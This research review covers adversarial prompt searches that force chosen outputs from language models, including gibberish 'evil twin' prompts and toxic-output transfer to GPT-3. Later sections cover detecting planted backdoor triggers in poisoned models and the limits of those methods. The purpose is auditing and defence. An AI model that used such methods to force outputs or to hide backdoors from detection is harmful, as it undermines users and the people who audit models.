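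The gap is much larger for exact strings, because there may be only a few forcing prompts among trillions. Suppose an auditor uses only two categories, "outputs the target" and "doesn't", and wants to rule out a probability above one in a billion for the target. At 95% confidence, this takes about 3.7 billion samples. If the samples were random eight-token GPT-2 prompts and none produced the target, as many as 4 × 10²⁸ prompts could still force it.

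## What the prompts look like and what they show about a model

One of Cherepanova and Zou's harmless targets was "Pet of the Day: September 27, 2017". GCG found this prompt for Llama-2-7B:

`Nabsolwiki od Pet of:[expressionpiatriDAY2 Septurusiebenicane}{\subfigure`

The model replied with the target and went on to describe the pet. Much of the prompt relates to the target, though as a whole it looks like noise. It contains "Pet of", "DAY", a 2, "Sept" and "sieben", which is German for seven. "\subfigure" is a command from LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the brackets also look like code. The rest is word fragments with no obvious connection to pets or dates.

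Other prompts have the same mixture. One prompt forces a sentence that thanks someone for news of a change in a deal. It includes "change", "deal" and "questo", Italian for "this". On average, about two of a prompt's 20 tokens also appear in the target, but prompts with more shared tokens didn't succeed significantly more often. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contain "wiki" or "Wikipedia", although those words never appear in the targets. Those words probably work by making encyclopedia-style text more likely.

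The order of the tokens has a little structure too. Cherepanova and Zou estimated how uncertain each token is, given the one before it. For Llama-2-7B, the figure was 13.35 bits for random tokens, 13.08 for found prompts and 12.06 for natural ones, which puts the found prompts about a fifth of the way from random to natural. The exact values are doubtful. Tokens drawn uniformly at random from Llama 2's vocabulary should give about 15 bits, so the sample was probably too small. Llama 2 assigned the found prompts probabilities as low as those of random tokens.

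On Llama 2, the gibberish prompts gave a lower loss than a plain request. With Wikipedia sentences as targets, the average loss per target token on the 7B model was 0.60 nats after successful gibberish prompts and 1.9 after "Repeat this sentence:" followed by the target. On Vicuna-7B the plain request did better, at 0.09 nats against 0.26. Much of Llama 2's loss on the plain request could come from the first target token alone, because a chat model that tends to open with a remark such as "Sure!" gives that token a low probability. The higher loss therefore doesn't show that Llama 2 can't repeat a sentence.

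### How easily the prompts break

Small changes ruin most of these prompts. On the two 7-billion-parameter models, removing or replacing one token made more than 70% of the working prompts fail, and changing two or more made over 90% fail. The paper's introduction gives a lower success rate, below 20%, after removing a single token. Shuffling four tokens broke more than 95% of the prompts, and deleting the punctuation broke 97%.

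Some of this fragility comes from the exact-match test, and Cherepanova and Zou didn't run the same test on natural prompts. If someone asks a model to repeat a 15-word sentence and then deletes a random word from the request, the deleted word will usually come from the sentence, and the model will repeat it wrongly. Even so, a user is unlikely to get the target by accident, because they would have to enter a found prompt almost perfectly.

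### Evil twins

Melamed and colleagues searched for unreadable prompts that act like a given natural prompt, and called them "evil twins". For "Name two ways to aerate soil.", the search returned "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". This twin lowered the average log-probability of Vicuna's responses to the original prompt by 3.7 nats, while GPT-4's guess at the prompt, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", lowered it by 19.4 nats.

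GPT-4's version is proper English, but it leaves out the number two and adds a mention of a garden. The twin is garbled but keeps recognizable parts of the request, including "aerate soil", "ways" and "két", which is Hungarian for "two".

To test whether the strange tokens matter, the team replaced each of a prompt's first six tokens in turn with a marker for an unknown token. This usually changed the model's behaviour more for the twins than for the natural prompts, so the strange tokens did affect its behaviour.

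On the Pythia models, shuffling the tokens disturbed the natural prompt more than its twin in all 100 pairs. On Mistral-7B this happened in only 25% of pairs, so token order usually mattered more in the twins.

### Which tokens carry the effect

*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, by three of the same researchers, extends this work to 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. The team also trained a small model on children's stories with whole words as tokens, which makes its twins easier to read. For the sentence "Bob proudly showed them the picture he had just printed.", the search returned a list of words that starts "Timothy telling None display colours page" and ends "mitten show puzzle!"

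The researchers removed one token at a time and measured how much the model's behaviour changed. In this twin, removing the exclamation mark changed it by 14.0 nats, removing "Timothy" by 2.6 and removing "Pete" by 0.7. In the natural sentence, removing the full stop changed it by 17.8 nats and removing "Bob" by 1.1. In both versions, the model's behaviour therefore depends mainly on the final punctuation mark and much less on the names.

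Across the models, one token usually had a much larger effect than the rest. That token was most often punctuation, and nouns were the largest group among the other influential tokens. Punctuation probably matters so much because it tends to come last, where the model makes its next prediction, and because it determines whether the text continues the sentence or starts a new one.

*Evil twins are not that evil* also found that the last token matters most and that many others have no effect on the output. The tokens it most often found to be interchangeable were largely numbers, word fragments and surnames such as "Smith" and "Moore".

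Differences between the tests may explain why some prompts contain filler tokens while others break when they lose one token. A change of 0.7 nats is small next to 14, but it can put the wrong token ahead at one position, which is enough to fail an exact-match test. The model had also generated the targets in *Evil twins are not that evil* itself, so they were probably easier to preserve than the sentences Cherepanova and Zou chose.

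Twins also use tokens that are rarer in the training data than those in natural prompts. The 2025 study suggests that models are undertrained on rare tokens, which might give these tokens a stronger signal during the search. A simpler explanation is that most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, so a search that chooses freely among them will use rare ones far more often than a human writer does.

### What happens inside the model

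The 2025 study trained simple linear classifiers on a few of the model's activations at the last token. This method was highly accurate at telling twins from natural prompts but, oddly, did little better than chance at telling natural prompts from random ones. In Cherepanova and Zou's plot of Llama 2's final activations, by contrast, natural, random and found prompts formed distinct clusters.

A classifier can be accurate even if the model doesn't rely on the differences the classifier detects. In most layers, when the researchers set the most distinctive activations to zero, the model's top predictions changed about as much for natural prompts as for twins.

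The researchers also converted the activations at every layer into next-token probabilities. In chat-tuned models, a twin and its original gave similar probabilities in the early layers, different ones in the middle layers, and similar ones again in the last few. The agreement at the end is expected, because the study kept only pairs with similar outputs. The difference in the middle suggests that a model can produce much the same response through different internal computations.

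### Making the prompts readable

Jones and colleagues tried to get more natural prompts by adding a fluency penalty and fixing the opening words, such as "She said" or "Did you hear that". One readable result was a joke, "call bullies cattle bc", which GPT-2 completes with "they are cowards". But fixing the opening words doesn't guarantee that the rest of the prompt reads naturally. In "John Snow is a corporate gigantic healthy", they fixed "John Snow is a", and the other three words don't fit together. Jones and colleagues picked the examples in their main text, so these examples don't show how often the changes help.

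A better model may also lead to more natural prompts. When ARCA ran without a fluency penalty, its prompts for GPT-J were more natural than its prompts for GPT-2 at every prompt length. Their log-perplexity, measured with GPT-3, was 0.6 to 5 points lower.

Making a prompt more readable can make it less effective. When Melamed and colleagues added a fluency penalty to their search, the twins had fewer strange tokens, but the search without the penalty came closer to the original prompt's behaviour in about 70% of cases. Removing about 15,000 tokens that don't occur in ordinary English from the 32,000-token vocabulary got rid of many special characters without a significant loss of effectiveness, though the resulting prompts weren't necessarily meaningful.

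The penalty helps reconstruct the original prompt only if that prompt was natural text. Skapars and colleagues found that it raised SODA's recovery rate from 95.7% to 98.1% on children's stories but lowered it from 79.5% to 75.3% on random tokens.

### Using a prompt on another model

Prompts found on one model sometimes work on others. Jones and colleagues took 100 three-token prompts that GPT-2 completed with two-token toxic comments and gave them to GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model. GPT-3 produced the same first token for half of them and a toxic output for a fifth.

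Evil twins seem to transfer better, although the test was more lenient. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 twins found on Vicuna-7B to other models from 2023 and 2024 and had GPT-4 rate how well each response answered the original prompt.

| Model | Responses with the top rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 75% |
| Vicuna-7B (used in the search) | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 62% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36% |

Gemini Pro did slightly better than the model used in the search, probably because the twins still contain much of the request in recognizable form. These searches started from GPT-4's readable guesses, and a capable model can work out the request from "aerate soil", "két" and "ways".

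Within the Pythia family, twins found on larger models worked very well on smaller ones, but those found on smaller models did worse on larger ones. None of these tests measured how often a prompt forces the same full sentence from a second model. Such transfer is probably rare, because the prompts break easily.

### What a forced string proves

Forcing a model to output a string shows that it can produce the string, but not that it tends to or was trained to. With a long prompt, much of the information in the output may come from the prompt. Llama 2 has 32,000²⁰ possible 20-token prompts, so choosing one can convey up to 207 nats of information. A 15-token sentence with an average loss of 3.2 nats per token needs only 48. The prompt could therefore specify the whole sentence four times over, and the model may contribute little beyond ordinary grammar and vocabulary. This is why memorization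 tests look for prompts shorter than the target.

Short, readable prompts are better evidence, but they are easy to overinterpret. Jones and colleagues count "Russia USPS chairman", which GPT-2 completes with "Ed Markey", as a factual error. But USPS is the United States Postal Service, so the prompt has no right answer, and GPT-2 produces a continuation for any prompt.

The model mistakenly completes "Kansas Treasurer" with "John Kennedy", but the cause is unclear. Kennedy was the treasurer of Louisiana before he became a senator, so the word "Treasurer" alone may have produced his name. Trying the prompt with other states would help settle that. To learn whether the model tends to make this mistake, an auditor could ask who the treasurer of Kansas is in several ordinary wordings and count the wrong answers.

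The ban on shared tokens is meant to keep the answer out of the prompt. It would reject the pet prompt, which repeats "Pet" and "of". But it wouldn't catch "sieben" or "questo", because these translations share no tokens with the original words. An auditor who wants to rule out hidden copies would have to check for translations and synonyms too.

Another rough check is to run the prompt on an unrelated model. If that model also outputs the target, the information may well be in the prompt, although both models could have learned the target from similar training data.

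Jones and colleagues note that their search method can't prove that a model lacks a particular failure, and that some failures can't be captured by a single prompt and output. For instance, a model might give worse advice to one group of people than to another without ever producing a single reply that looks wrong.

### When many prompts fit the same output

If an investigator wants to know which prompt someone used, a short output alone is poor evidence. When SODA had one output token to match, 98% of the prompts it accepted were not the original, compared with 15% when it had 25.

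Giving SODA a few of the model's scores reduces false matches far more than giving it extra text. When SODA also received the highest score at each position, false matches fell to 78.6% with one output token and to zero with two. The zero is based on only about 130 accepted prompts, so the true rate could still be around 2%. With the two highest scores at each position, there were no false matches at any output length.

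These tests used prompts of at most three tokens. Each extra token multiplies the number of possible prompts by about 50,000, so far more of them will produce the same text. If a search finds a 20-token prompt that produces a short sentence, that prompt is almost certainly not the one someone originally used.

### Planted triggers as a test

Planted triggers make a good test because investigators can check their answers. In the 2023 trojan detection contest, the best teams found prompts that forced the model to output nearly all the target strings, but no team identified the planted triggers. To find out why, Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at known planted triggers and checked whether it moved away. It stayed at only 5.5% of them in the practice round and about 33% in the final round. Running GCG for fifty steps from a planted trigger lowered the target loss by about 70% in the practice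 round and 30% in the final round.

Other prompts usually scored better than the planted triggers, so a stronger optimizer would only move away from the triggers more efficiently. Maloyan and colleagues report that several other objectives also failed to single out the triggers.

SODA did recover six planted triggers exactly. Four were lists of five unrelated words, such as "older filter then brands external", and two were strings of random letters and digits. But Skapars and colleagues gave the search much more information about each trigger than the contestants had.

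| | Contest teams | SODA |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about each unknown trigger | the target string | the model's output scores |
| Other help | triggers for 20 other targets, and the model before the triggers were added | the trigger's length, which SODA needs in advance |
| Model | final-round models | practice-round Pythia-1.4B |
| Planted triggers identified | none | six |

The output scores probably explain most of the difference, because SODA recovered many more random prompts from full scores than from text alone. A direct comparison would require running SODA with only the contest's target strings, or GCG with the scores.

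The six successes show that the method can work, but not how often. Skapars and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and don't say how many of the model's 1,000 triggers the search missed. The method also needs scores recorded while the trigger was in use. A company that logs these scores could use the method to investigate an incident, but someone who has only the weights and suspects a trigger could not, because getting the scores requires running the model on the unknown trigger.

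Real investigators would usually have less information than the contestants, who knew every target string. Maloyan and colleagues add that it may be possible to plant triggers that nobody can find without breaking a cryptographic assumption, though published work has shown this only for toy models.

### Recent searches for planted triggers

*ToxScreen* (2026) examines whether a defender can tell that someone has poisoned a model. It assumes the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but doesn't have the poisoned training data. One of its methods uses GCG to find a five-token suffix that makes a fixed opening phrase likely. Another inserts about 24,000 random vocabulary tokens, plus the planted trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranks the tokens and trigger by how often each sets off the behaviour.

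*ToxScreen* counts a search as successful only if it returns the planted trigger, and treats any other high-scoring token as a false positive. This avoids the contest's problem of mistaking a working prompt for the planted one. The token test is still easier than a real investigation, because the list always includes the trigger and the test inserts each token in the position used in training. GCG can often find a suffix that makes even a clean model output a common phrase, so finding one is evidence of poisoning only if the same search fails on clean models.

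Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner instead tries to make the model reproduce memorized examples of the poisoned training data, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). It then takes pieces of text that recur in these examples as candidates and ranks them by their effects on the model's outputs and attention. This should favour the phrases used in training over other prompts that happen to work.

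For triggers with a fixed output, the scanner flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models tested on a harder task, where the trigger made models write insecure code and the output varied. It may miss triggers that vary with context, especially if the attacker has trained the model not to react to triggers that are close to the real one.
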